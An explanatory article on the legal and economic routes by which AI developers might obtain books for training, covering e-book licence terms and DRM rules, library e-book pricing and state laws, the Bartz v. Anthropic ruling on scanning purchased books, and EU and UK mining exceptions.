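The US exemption for text and data mining lets researchers at nonprofit universities, and students or IT staff working under their direction, unlock e-books to build a collection for analysis. The purpose must be scholarly research or teaching. The university must own the copies or hold a licence with no time limit on access, and must keep the collection secure. The 2024 version made it easier for researchers at other nonprofit universities to use a collection for their own projects.

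A commercial developer does not meet the first condition. Paying a university to unlock the books would not help much, because the work must still be solely for scholarly research and teaching, and the security conditions would prevent the university from handing over the text. A university team that trained a language model for research has a better claim, though releasing the model for commercial use would weaken that claim.

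The exemption lifts only the ban on circumvention, so any copying must still be lawful and the university must still keep to its contracts. It also does not legalise the sale of unlocking tools.

The current exemption runs until October 2027, and the next rulemaking will set the terms for the three years after that, so it cannot give developers a right to unlock e-books before then. A petitioner seeking a commercial exemption would have to show that the intended use is likely to be non-infringing, which would be difficult while judges still disagree about training.

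### Whether a court would enforce the terms against training

Even without a lock, the retailer's terms might stop a developer from training on an e-book, but only if the developer agreed to them, they cover training, and federal copyright law does not override them.

A seller can usually prove that the buyer agreed to its terms. American courts enforce online terms when the customer had reasonable notice of them and did something that clearly signalled consent. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users could download a program without scrolling down to the terms, and the Second Circuit held that they had not agreed to them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms behind a link at the bottom of a web page. But a shop that requires an account and puts a notice next to the order button can generally enforce its terms. A company is normally bound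 when an employee accepts terms on its behalf.

Denying that it agreed to the contract would also be awkward for the developer, because the contract gives it permission to download the book. Without the contract, the developer would have to argue that payment alone implied permission to possess a copy.

Whether the terms cover AI training depends on general words such as "personal, non-commercial use". Courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, and a developer could point out that Amazon's specific ban on machine learning applies only to AI-generated content. That argument might help a nonprofit researcher, but it is weak for a company selling access to a model, because the ban on commercial use would apply even if Amazon had never mentioned AI.

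The hardest question is whether federal copyright law overrides the contract. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to the exclusive rights of copyright, and contract law is state law. If a contract forbids copying that fair use allows, a developer can argue that the seller is using state law to expand its copyright.

Most appeals courts have been sceptical of the argument that copyright law overrides licence terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM whose terms barred commercial use, then put the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still enforced the terms. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright is a right against the whole world, while a contract affects only the people who make it. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced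 a ban on reverse engineering software, even though reverse engineering can be fair use. One judge dissented, arguing that a seller should not be able to abolish fair use through a standard-form contract.

The Second Circuit has been more receptive to the argument that copyright law displaces contract claims over copying. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the lyrics website Genius alleged that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim because a promise not to copy was in substance the same as the reproduction right. The ruling is a summary order, which carries less weight as precedent.

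Judge Alsup reached a similar result on different grounds in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about a company that collected public posts from the social network X. He held that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system, which would conflict with the one Congress had made. But X was trying to control posts whose copyright belonged to other people. The same reasoning could be used against a retailer such as Amazon, which does not own the copyright in most of the books it sells. It would be weaker against a publisher enforcing limits on its own titles.

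*Contractual Override*, an article by Hansen, Xu and Samberg that grew out of a February 2025 workshop for libraries and researchers, argues that contracts should not be able to remove fair use. They say Congress made copyright owners' exclusive rights subject to limitations such as fair use, and that a licence which keeps the rights but deletes the limitations upsets that balance. They concede that the United States has no clear statute preventing this, whereas the EU protects some text and data mining for research against contrary contract terms. Without such a statute, a developer has to win this argument in court, and outside the Second Circuit the precedents mostly favour the seller.

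The *ProCD* reasoning looks strained when applied to e-books. Easterbrook could treat a contract as a private matter because anyone who had not agreed to it could still use the material. If every retailer imposes similar terms, and nobody can lawfully buy an e-book second-hand, the contracts bind almost everyone who could get a copy. They still do not amount to a right against the world, because a developer can buy the same title on paper and avoid them.

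### What a developer would owe

In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit separated terms that limit the scope of a licence from ordinary promises. Breaking a promise is only a breach of contract, but exceeding the scope can be infringement if the conduct also involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. A limit to personal, non-commercial use looks like a limit on scope, and training involves reproduction, so a publisher could have an infringement claim against a developer unless the copying was fair use.

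Fair use does not require permission, so if training on the book is fair use, a developer that goes beyond the licence does not infringe copyright, and the seller has only a contract claim. If training is not fair use, statutory damages are $750 to $30,000 for each book that was registered in time, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

Contract damages compensate the seller for its loss, and a retailer that received the full price may struggle to show one. A publisher has a better case, since it could claim the fee it would have charged for a training licence, but it must first show that it can sue on the contract. Google's 2024 terms expressly named rights holders as beneficiaries who may enforce the provisions on their own content. Amazon's terms make the publisher or other "Content Provider" the party that grants the licence, which suggests that it can sue too. If publishers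 can sue on the contract, buying e-books lacks one of the main advantages of buying paper.

Amazon can also enforce its terms without going to court, by ending the agreement and immediately revoking the customer's access to their books without a refund. A developer with a million titles in its account would depend on the goodwill of a company that may compete with it.

Breaking DRM may also weaken a developer's fair-use defence. The Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on AI training that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should count against fair use but not settle the question by itself. A developer that broke DRM to copy e-books would face that objection, while one that bought and scanned paperbacks would not.

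### Three purchases

A developer that buys a recent novel from the Kindle store, strips the DRM and trains on the text breaks Amazon's ban on circumvention and its limit to personal use. It probably also violates section 1201, and as a commercial company it cannot use the exemption for text and data mining. Winning on fair use would defeat the infringement claim but not the contract or circumvention claims. Damages for breach of contract might be only the price of a licence, but damages for circumvention have a fixed minimum for each violation. Buying the Kindle edition is probably the worst lawful way for a developer to pay for a copy of the novel.

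Some publishers sell e-books without digital locks, and section 1201 does not apply to those files. The remaining restrictions depend on the shop. Even without an AI clause, Kobo's 2021 terms prohibit reproduction in general and any use that is not personal and non-commercial. Ontario law also governs Kobo's sales. Section 301 displaces the laws of US states, so the argument that copyright law overrides the contract may not apply.

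If a small publisher sells the developer the same file from its own website with only a copyright notice, no contract forbids training on it. "All rights reserved" adds nothing to the rights that copyright already gives. Like the buyer of a paperback, the developer then needs only fair use, and it gets cleaner text without the cost of scanning. This is the one kind of retail e-book that could replace paper directly, but supply is limited because the largest publishers generally use DRM and sell mainly through retailers with terms like those above.

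A library loan gives a developer the least control over an e-book. The loan expires, the borrower never owns the copy, and a public library's e-books normally come with DRM. Even a university researcher would have trouble using the text and data mining exemption on a borrowed e-book, because the exemption requires access without a time limit.

University libraries offer longer access, but under their own contracts. Tübingen University Library's *Terms of use* prohibit commercial use and systematic downloading of e-books, and permit data mining only where the provider allows it. Kyoto University Library's *Conditions of Use and Licensing Restrictions for E-Resource* warn that training generative AI may need the publisher's special permission or a separate agreement. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Unfair licensing practices* (2025) lists prohibitions on data mining and AI among the restrictive terms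 that libraries have encountered.

The borrower has usually not signed the library's contract with the publisher, so the publisher may find it easier to act against the library. According to Hansen and colleagues, publishers send libraries letters threatening damages over what individual researchers have done, and have cut off a whole campus's access because of one user's alleged misuse. Some try to make the library liable for everything its users do. In 2024, a consortium of Finnish libraries and universities failed to reach a deal with the American Chemical Society because the two sides could not agree on liability. Libraries facing these risks have good reason to stop a developer from downloading their collections, whatever a court might decide about fair use.

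## Why publishers license e-books instead of selling them

Most large publishers license e-books because a licence lets them control resale and lending, and therefore prices. Copyright law would also let them sell the files outright, as a few small publishers do. Lamdan and colleagues found in interviews that publishers also hoped licensing would keep free copies off unauthorised websites, and that platforms such as Amazon wanted to keep their customers and collect data about them. The researchers thought it unclear whether licensing had brought publishers the extra revenue they expected.

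### What resale would do to the price

A publisher is the only source of new copies of a title, but anyone who owns a copy can compete with the publisher by reselling it. Wear and postage limit that competition for paper books. A used e-book is as good as a new one and needs no postage, so its owner could undercut the publisher by a few cents, and readers would have no reason to pay full price.

The numbers in this example are invented, although the first two prices are close to real ones. A thousand readers would each pay up to $14 for a novel. A hundred libraries would each pay up to $55, because each lends it to many people. Two companies would each pay up to $1,000 to use the text in their products. Delivering a copy costs nothing.

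| | Readers | Libraries | Companies | Publisher's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, no resale | 1,000 at $14 | 100 at $55 | 2 at $1,000 | $21,500 |
| Outright sale at one price | 1,000 at $14 | 100 at $14 | 2 at $14 | $15,428 |
| Outright sale, 400 readers buy used | 600 at $14 | 100 at $14 | 2 at $14 | $9,828 |

Licences keep the three groups apart because they bar readers from passing copies to libraries or companies. If the publisher sells copies outright, libraries and companies can buy the $14 version, as they can with a paperback. The publisher then has to charge everyone one price, and $14 is the best choice because at $55 it would lose every reader and earn only $5,610. Revenue falls again when readers resell the copies they have finished reading. The publisher could cut its price to win back the 400 people who buy used copies, but it would then earn less on every other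 copy.

The example overstates the loss in one respect, because the publisher can recover some of the resale value in the original price. A reader who expects to resell a novel for $6 may pay $20 for it. But the publisher would have to guess how often each copy will change hands. One file could serve ten readers in a row, and few first buyers would pay a price that reflected all ten.

Separate prices can also help ordinary readers. If the example had 400 libraries instead of 100, a publisher limited to one price would earn more at $55 than at $14, and no reader would buy the book. Judge Easterbrook made a similar argument in *ProCD*, the case about a telephone directory on CD-ROM. The company charged the public less than it charged businesses, and he reasoned that the public would have paid more under a single price. Like the customer in that case, a developer that trained on a Kindle book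 would be using a consumer-priced copy commercially.

### What libraries pay

Public libraries are the best-documented example of customers who pay a different price from other buyers. According to *Messaging the E-books Crisis* (Ottenfeld, 2026), a campaign guide from the Urban Libraries Council, a library pays about $16 for a hardback with a $30 list price. The first-sale doctrine lets the library lend that copy until it wears out. For an e-book, the library needs a licence, usually through a distributor such as OverDrive. A standard licence from a large publisher serves one borrower at a time and typically ends after two years or 26 loans, and the library must then pay again to keep the title.

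HarperCollins introduced its 26-loan limit in 2011, and many libraries boycotted it, according to School Library Journal's *Penguin Random House Announces New Ebook Terms of Sale for Libraries*. Penguin Random House at first offered permanent licences at high prices. In a statement reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Penguin Random House Release New Unified Terms of Service* (2015), the company justified those prices by saying that libraries have to replace worn print books but not e-books, and it lowered its top price from $85 to $65. In October 2018 it switched to two-year licences costing at most $55 for most adult titles, according to Library Journal's *Librarians React to New Penguin Random House Ebook Terms*. Hachette made the same switch in July 2019. Under these limits, libraries that want to keep lending an e-book must eventually buy it again, as they do with worn paper books.

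Publishers have also delayed library access to new e-books, which the industry calls windowing. Publishers Weekly's *Hachette Book Group Changes Library E-book Terms* describes Macmillan as the most prominent target of librarians' criticism. In July 2018 Macmillan began making libraries wait four months for new e-books from its Tor imprint. In November 2019 it began limiting each library system to licensing one copy of any new e-book for the first eight weeks, a rule it dropped in March 2020. Delays separate customers by how long they are willing to wait, since those who want the book immediately have to buy it.

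The King County Library System, near Seattle, supplied Ottenfeld with the prices of four popular novels in 2026:

| Novel | Publisher | Library e-book licence | Print list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ironwood*, Michael Connelly | Hachette | $75 | $32 |
| *The Final Target*, Nora Roberts | Macmillan | $60 | $30 |
| *Theo of Golden*, Allen Levi | Simon & Schuster | $60 | $30 |
| *The Midnight Train*, Matt Haig | Penguin Random House | $55 | $30 |

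A consumer pays about $13 for a typical e-book, so these libraries pay roughly four to six times as much. Campaigners often put the multiple at ten. The New York Times article that Ottenfeld quotes reached that figure by adding the cost of time and loan limits and comparing the total with print.

HarperCollins, the fifth of the large publishers, has raised its prices fastest. *Publisher Price Watch*, in which the library advocacy group ReadersFirst tracks 20 popular titles from each publisher, found that the price of the company's 26-loan licence rose by 12.9 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. By May 2026 the annual rate since 2022 was 17.3 per cent, according to LibLime's *Checked Out* (2026), so the price had nearly doubled. Hachette's licence price rose by 3 per cent a year up to 2025, and the other three publishers' prices barely changed. Some publishers charge libraries far less.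 In ReadersFirst's *Publisher Price Watch Methodology*, 20 popular e-books from Sourcebooks cost an average of $14.74.

The cost per loan depends on how often people borrow the book. If a library lends a $55 two-year licence every two weeks without a gap, it gets 52 loans at about $1.06 each. If only four people borrow the book in those two years, each loan costs $13.75, about the price of the Kindle edition. A 26-loan licence with no time limit suits such a book better. According to School Library Journal, some libraries that had not joined the boycott later reported that many titles never reached the 26-loan limit.

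### Lost sales and lost collections

Publishers and authors argue that library e-books replace sales because readers can borrow them at home with a few taps, without the trip to the library that a paper book requires. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, has called the wait for a library e-book the only friction left, and cheap, unlimited licences would remove that wait.

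The Guild and the Association of American Publishers commissioned Jéssica Dutra and Robert Stoner of Secretariat Advisors, an economic consultancy, to study how library e-lending affects book sales. The association's summary, *New Study Analyzes the Impact of Library E-Lending on Commercial Book Markets* (2026), reports that consumer print sales fell by about 0.85 to 1.0 per cent for each percentage point that e-books gained as a share of public libraries' collections. The study also found that loans of a title replaced retail sales of the same title, especially soon after publication, and that lending bestsellers did not help readers discover them.

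The estimate for print is large. A ten-point rise in the e-book share would imply print sales 8.5 to 10 per cent lower than otherwise. Lending may not be the cause of such a drop, because readers who are losing interest in print would buy fewer paper books and also push their libraries towards e-books. The Association of American Publishers' own figures show that US hardback revenue grew by 3.9 per cent in 2025 and paperback revenue by 2.1 per cent, although both might have grown faster without library e-books. The finding about individual titles is more direct evidence of lost sales. Both sponsors oppose the state laws that the study criticises, so an independent replication would help.

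Libraries object first to the cost. Members of the Urban Libraries Council spent $1.54 per resident on e-books in 2019 and $2.72 in 2024, according to Ottenfeld. In Rhode Island, 1,500 people were at one point waiting for digital copies of a single novel, *The Correspondent*. The state's libraries had spent more than $3,400 on licences for it, most of which expire at the end of 2026, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Assembly passes bill to help libraries provide audio books, e-books* (2026). Renewing licences leaves libraries less money for books by new authors.

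Libraries also worry about preservation, because a library that stops paying has no copy left, and its contract may forbid it to make one for safekeeping. In *Protecting Progress*, a 2025 law article, Chon argues that charging libraries far more than the print price is copyright misuse, a doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce a copyright until the owner stops abusing it. She points out that Britain's copyright statute of 1710 gave nine libraries free copies of new books and let anyone complain about excessive prices. She concedes that her argument is novel.

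Dutra and Stoner's results support high prices or delays for new bestsellers more than they support expiry dates on older books. If lending displaces sales mainly in a book's early months, a two-year licence on a ten-year-old novel probably protects few sales, but the library loses the book when the licence ends.

### State laws on library e-books

Maryland passed the first law on library e-books in 2021. Publishers that sold e-books to consumers also had to license them to libraries on reasonable terms, as Axios' *Libraries enlist states in fight over ebook rules* (2021) explains. The publishers' association sued, and in 2022 a federal judge struck the law down because it conflicted with federal copyright law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had already vetoed a similar bill.

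Connecticut took a different approach in 2025 by regulating libraries instead of publishers, as infoDOCKET's *Connecticut Libraries Applaud State House and Senate Passage of E-Book Legislation* (2025) explains. Its law would bar publicly funded libraries from agreeing to e-book contracts that restrict certain customary lending and operations. Supporters hope courts will treat this as a state controlling its own purchasing. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Prohibiting Libraries from Agreeing to Certain Terms* (2025), the ban starts only after other states with a combined population of at least seven million pass similar laws.

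Rhode Island's version became law on 18 June 2026 without the governor's signature, Castro (2026) reported for Rhode Island Current. The law bars libraries from signing contracts that charge them more than the public pays, impose a fee per loan or cap the number of loans. It takes effect only when at least four other states, with a combined population of ten million, have similar laws. The publishers' association calls it unconstitutional and says it would strip authors of their rights.

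Neither Connecticut's law nor Rhode Island's is in force. Illinois's lower house passed a bill 99–0 in April 2026, and it was awaiting legal review in the state Senate in late November, according to Albanese (2026), in *The Queue*. A New Jersey bill had cleared an Assembly committee, and a Senate committee was due to consider it on 30 November. Either state has enough people to activate Connecticut's law if its bill passes. Rhode Island's law would still need one more state even if both bills passed. Penguin Random House, Macmillan and Sourcebooks have backed a new nonprofit, the American Center for Reading and Expression, which is lobbying against both bills.

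Publishers could also refuse to license e-books to libraries, and a law that limits only what libraries may sign cannot prevent that. During Rhode Island's debate, publishing interests warned that publishers might stop supplying the state's libraries with digital books, according to a Connecticut Library Consortium statement reprinted in Price (2026), *After Rhode Island Victory, Connecticut Libraries Call on More States*.

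### What this pricing means for an AI developer

None of these laws would help an AI developer, since they cover only publicly funded libraries. But library pricing gives a good idea of how publishers are likely to treat developers. A reader pays about $14 to read a novel, and a library pays $55 or more to lend it for two years. A developer can use a single copy to train all its models, so the publisher may have only one chance to charge it.

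Publishers set the consumer price for people who read books, and they have little reason to offer it to developers. If five developers each bought a novel at $14, the sales would bring in $70 before the retailer's share. The publisher loses almost nothing by refusing those sales, while accepting them would undercut any higher price it hoped to charge for training. The retail ban on commercial use therefore lets publishers price books separately for developers and readers, as library licences do for libraries and readers. Developers are meant to buy a training licence, which a publisher can price according to what the text is worth to them.

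An expiring licence, like those libraries get for e-books, would be harder to enforce against an AI developer. OverDrive can end a library's access when the licence runs out, but deleting a book file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. So a publisher would have reason to charge more upfront, or to limit by contract which models may use the text.

Publishers can charge AI developers only so much for e-books while developers can buy and scan print copies instead. A bookshop charges a developer the same price as anyone else. A new print copy of a popular book costs about $16.50 on Amazon, and Google's scanning cost roughly $16 a book, so a developer has little reason to pay much more than $33 for a file alone. To charge more, a publisher has to offer something a print copy lacks, such as more accurate text or permission to train. If courts decide that scanning and training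 on purchased books is fair use, that permission is worth little beyond the legal certainty it brings. If they decide the opposite, developers can no longer avoid the publisher's price by scanning print copies.

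## Is scanning a purchased paper book fair use?

By August 2026, only one American judge had approved buying books, scanning them and throwing the paper away. Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025 that Anthropic's scanning of its purchased books was fair use. Copyhype (2026), a copyright news site, described the ruling as a single district court decision at odds with earlier cases. The parties agreed to settle two months after the ruling, so no appeals court reviewed it.

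### Three findings

Anthropic argued that it had used books for one purpose, training. The authors argued that there were at least two uses: building a permanent library, and training models on selections from it. Judge Alsup agreed with the authors that the library was a separate use, and he then considered bought and pirated library books separately. This is how the four fair-use factors came out in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California:

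| Factor | Copies used in training | Scans of bought books | Pirated library files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Strongly favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount used | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Market effect | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

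Courts call a use transformative when it gives a work a new purpose rather than replacing the original. Judge Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative". He compared a model to a person who reads the classics, remembers them and writes something new, and said it would be unthinkable to make that person pay each time they remembered a book. The authors had not alleged that Claude, Anthropic's model, ever gave users copies or close imitations of their books, and he stressed that such a case would be different.

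The plaintiffs argued that trained models would produce an explosion of competing books. Judge Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria rejected that comparison, because one person with a model can produce far more competing text than any pupil could. Judge Alsup also gave no weight to the licence fees the plaintiffs might have earned.

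Every factor weighed against fair use for the pirated files. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept the files even after deciding not to train on them. Buying a paper copy later did not excuse the download, although it might have reduced the damages.

Judge Alsup did not rule on the copies of library books that engineers had made for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them. A developer that scans books lawfully therefore cannot assume that every use of the scans is allowed.

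### The replacement argument

Anthropic wanted the court to treat scanning as a step towards training, so that one defence would cover both. Judge Alsup refused, and approved the scans on a narrower argument with four premises:

1. Anthropic lawfully owned each paper book and was entitled to keep it.
2. Scanning did not increase the number of copies in its library.
3. Nobody outside the company received the scans.
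4. Anthropic's contractors destroyed the paper originals.

He concluded that the file had simply replaced the book. Anthropic gained shelf space and the ability to search the text, neither of which is part of what an author creates, so the company had taken nothing that the Copyright Act reserves to the copyright owner.

Lawful ownership is the easiest premise to establish. The authors did not complain that Anthropic had failed to pay for the paper copies, and a second-hand copy counts as much as a new one. Borrowed books would not count, because the borrower has no right to keep them.

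Scanning added no copies to Anthropic's library, but only one person at a time can read a paper book, whereas "hundreds of engineers" could open the scanned files. Each training run also made many more copies. Judge Alsup dealt with those in a separate finding that training was fair use, so a developer needs to win on both scanning and training. If a higher court agreed that scanning was fair use but decided that training was not, the developer would have a lawful digital library that it could not train on.

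Anthropic kept its scans to itself, and the plaintiffs found no evidence that it planned to do otherwise. This premise would fail for a scanning firm that bought one copy of a novel and sold the file to five developers. It might also be a problem for companies that, unlike Anthropic, publish their models' weights. Judge Alsup assumed, as the plaintiffs claimed, that a trained model contains compressed copies of books. On that assumption, a company that published its weights could be distributing those copies.

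The legal support for calling a change of format transformative is fairly weak. Judge Alsup relied on a remark in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1992 case about an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The judge there suggested that copying articles onto microfilm to save space might have been transformative, but Texaco lost. Judge Alsup also cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that households could record television programmes to watch later. That decision concerned private, non-commercial copying, whereas Anthropic is a commercial company. Judge Alsup acknowledged this but thought it mattered less than whether Anthropic had exploited anything reserved to the authors.

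His treatment of lost sales is easier to challenge. He assumed that if Anthropic had not been able to buy used paper copies, it would have bought new digital copies from the authors, who could have charged more for them. He disregarded the loss because copyright gives its owners no right to "charge different purchasers different prices for the same book". The Supreme Court had said this in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), which concerned the resale of textbooks the publisher had printed and sold abroad. A scan is a copy the publisher did not make, and authors could reply that the reproduction right lets them charge separately for a new format.

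Anthropic won on its scans even though Judge Alsup decided the point on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and so had to resolve doubts about the facts in the authors' favour. This also strengthens the case for Anthropic, though its critics tend to overlook it.

### Does the developer have to destroy the paper?

Judge Alsup relied on the destruction of the print copies. He mentioned it under the first and third factors, and again in his conclusion, where he found the scanning fair use "as the purchased print copy was destroyed and its digital replacement not redistributed". But he did not make destruction a condition of fair use or say that a company that kept the paper would lose.

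Some of his reasoning, however, suggests that destroying the paper copies strengthened Anthropic's defence but might not have been necessary for it to succeed. He wrote that converting a book to save space and make it searchable was "transformative for that reason alone". He also found Anthropic's scanning "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in the television case and in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which concerned Google's scanning of library books. Courts had excused the copying in both cases, although it had increased the number of copies.

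Still, a careful developer has a legal reason to destroy the books it scans. Suppose it scans a novel without damaging it, then gives away or resells the paperback. The first-sale doctrine allows this, but someone else now has the novel and the developer still has its text, so the file has not replaced the paperback. Storing the paperback is less risky because nobody else gets to read it, but the developer then has two copies instead of one.

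Kupferschmid (2026) criticises this result in *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction*. He leads the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and argues that the reproduction right should have no "destroy the original copy" exception. He notes that some scanners can read a book without damaging it. He also cites news reports that developers are destroying rare and out-of-print titles, and argues that courts should count this against fair use because copyright exists to spread works.

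Destroying the scanned books could be a serious loss if they are among the last few copies of a title, since a scan on a company's private server does not preserve the book for the public. The loss is a weaker legal argument, because copyright gives an author no power to stop the owner of a book from pulping it. A court could consider the public interest in preservation, but Judge Alsup counted the destruction of the print copies in the developer's favour.

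Destroying the paper books is also risky for the developer. If a later court rejected the replacement argument, a company with a million scanned titles, all registered in time, would normally face at least $750 million in statutory damages and would no longer have the paper copies to use instead.

### Objections from earlier cases

Kupferschmid argues that the ruling conflicts with precedent in the Second and Ninth Circuits, the appeals courts that cover New York and California. Judge Alsup's order does not mention three of the cases that critics most often cite against it: *ReDigi*, *Hachette v. Internet Archive* and *Disney v. VidAngel*.

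*ReDigi* is the closest precedent in its reasoning. The music resale company also argued that one copy had replaced another, but the Second Circuit held that this was still reproduction because it made a new copy. Judge Alsup's ruling is consistent with that holding, since he treated the scan as a reproduction and excused it as fair use. ReDigi lost on fair use mainly because it sold its copies to the record companies' own customers, which Anthropic did not do.

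*Hachette v. Internet Archive* is closer on the facts. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, scanned paper books, put the originals in storage and lent out the scans. It normally allowed only as many loans at once as there were paper copies, although it lifted that limit for some months in 2020. Four publishers sued over 127 titles. In 2024 the Second Circuit rejected the fair-use defence, even for loans matched one-to-one with paper copies. It accepted that the lending was non-commercial, but found that readers used the scans as they would use the publishers' own e-books, so free loans threatened that market.

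The Second Circuit also regarded a change of medium as typical of a derivative work, an adaptation such as a translation or a film, which the copyright owner has the exclusive right to make. Judge Alsup disagreed, reasoning that scanning a book adds no new content and so makes no derivative work. But the *Bartz* plaintiffs had conceded that they were not suing over adaptations. Another plaintiff could make that claim and, in New York, cite *Hachette* in support.

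VidAngel bought film discs, broke their encryption and streamed the films without the scenes each customer chose to leave out. A customer could buy a film for $20 and sell it back for $19, so each viewing cost about a dollar. The company said it owned a disc for every customer. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind trial judges in California, ruled against VidAngel in 2017. The court doubted that copying a work to use it in another place or format is ever fair use, and said that VidAngel was in any case streaming films to the public for profit.

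Kupferschmid also cites *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) and *UMG Recordings v. MP3.com* (2000), in which courts rejected similar arguments from online music services. He places *MP3.com* in the Ninth Circuit, but a New York trial court decided it. Judge Alsup did discuss *Napster*, and distinguished it because Napster's users had passed copies to millions of strangers.

In all of these cases the copier supplied the work to the public, usually in competition with the copyright owner. Anthropic did not, so none of them settles whether an internal scan is fair use. But they make it harder to argue that changing a work's format is transformative in itself. An appeals court could easily disagree with Judge Alsup on that point and still allow the scanning for another reason.

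The best alternative comes from the book-scanning cases that Google and a group of universities won. Google borrowed millions of books from libraries, scanned them, and let the public search the text and see short extracts. The universities pooled scans of books they owned in HathiTrust, which told users which pages contained a search term and gave full texts to people with print disabilities. The Second Circuit held in 2014 that HathiTrust's uses were fair, and in 2015 that Google's were. In both cases the paper books were kept, so scanning increased the number of copies.

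Kupferschmid replies that in those cases the libraries got their books back and the public did not get full copies. The public did not get Anthropic's scans either, so the only real difference he identifies is that Anthropic destroyed the paper books. It is hard to see how returning a book makes its scan less of a copy. A stronger distinction is that Google's search tool helped readers find books, while a language model usually does not lead its users to the books it was trained on. If a court nevertheless considers training transformative, as Judge Alsup did, *Google* supports scanning a book for that purpose whether or not the paper copy is kept.

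### The settlement and later lawsuits

After the ruling, the *Bartz* case was heading for a trial on the pirated files, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who now has the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, four times the usual minimum award. Rights holders had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April, and the owners of 1,802 works had opted out.

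Appeals have delayed the end of the case. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three from August 2026, none of them about scanning. Two came from law firms seeking a share of the fees, and the third came from a class member who objected to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

The settlement compensates for piracy and does not require Anthropic to stop scanning books. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries but not its scanned copies, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*. One objector asked for an end to training on scanned books, but Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection as beyond the scope of the settlement.

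The Authors Guild explains that class members gave up only claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their works up to 25 August 2025. These probably include claims about past scanning of the listed titles. Copyright owners of unlisted books keep all their claims, and all owners keep any claims about scanning after that date.

Some authors who opted out are now contesting the point. In May 2026, 34 plaintiffs filed *Kwon v. Anthropic* in the same federal district. Their complaint alleges that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of physical books "without authorization" and embedded near-verbatim copies of the plaintiffs' works in its models. The other opt-out suits that Writer Beware describes focus on pirated files.

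Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Reuters that the ruling on training "remains the law today". The ruling still stands, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Anyone who relies on it to scan books takes the risk that the Ninth Circuit, or perhaps the Supreme Court, will decide otherwise.

### Would the reasoning cover a purchased e-book?

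Judge Alsup did not rule on purchased e-books, and the replacement argument applies poorly to them. It assumes that the buyer owns the copy, which a Kindle customer probably does not. Deleting the downloaded file after extracting the text would also not show that one copy had replaced another, because Amazon still holds the book and the customer can usually download it again.

Extracting the text of an e-book also lacks the benefits that excused scanning paper books, because an e-book already takes up no shelf space and its reader can already search it. Extraction instead frees the developer from the digital lock and the retailer's app. VidAngel also lost on section 1201, because owning a disc did not give it permission to break the encryption, and a buyer of e-books would have the same problem.

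A developer that buys an e-book file outright from a small publisher, with no digital lock or restrictive terms, does not need the replacement argument, because it does not have to change the book's format. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, this would be a safer purchase than a paperback.

A developer could also argue for fair use without relying on owning the book or destroying the print copy. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade bought Sega's game cartridges and copied the code to learn how to make compatible games. The Ninth Circuit excused the copying because it was necessary for that one purpose. Judge Alsup distinguished the case from Anthropic's library, which was kept indefinitely for many purposes. A developer that bought a book, copied it only for training and then deleted the copies would be closer to *Sega*. The argument could work for paper books or e-books, although a Kindle buyer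 would still face the contract and section 1201 claims.

### Scanning and data mining in the EU and the UK

Neither the EU nor the UK has a general fair-use defence, so a company that scans books there needs a specific exception. If no exception applies, buying a print copy and destroying it after scanning does not make the scan lawful.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains its text and data mining exception for companies. Buying a paperback should meet the exception's condition of lawful access. The exception may not cover scanning the book, though, because the directive defines mining as the analysis of text already in digital form. German law explicitly covers both digital and digitised works. A developer may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires, so a plan like Anthropic's to store everything forever would not qualify.

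Rights holders can opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving their rights. Under the directive, the reservation should be machine-readable for material online, but for other works the recitals allow a contract term or a simple declaration, such as the notice Penguin Random House prints in its books. A contract term can therefore opt an e-book out, at least where the publisher itself has made the reservation. A retailer's general ban on data mining is less certain to count. Universities, libraries and similar bodies have a separate exception for scientific research, which neither an opt-out nor a contract can override.

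It is also unclear how much of training the exception covers. In November 2025, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court ruled that the exception did not apply to a model that had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The same problem would arise if a model could reproduce a novel, however the developer obtained the book.

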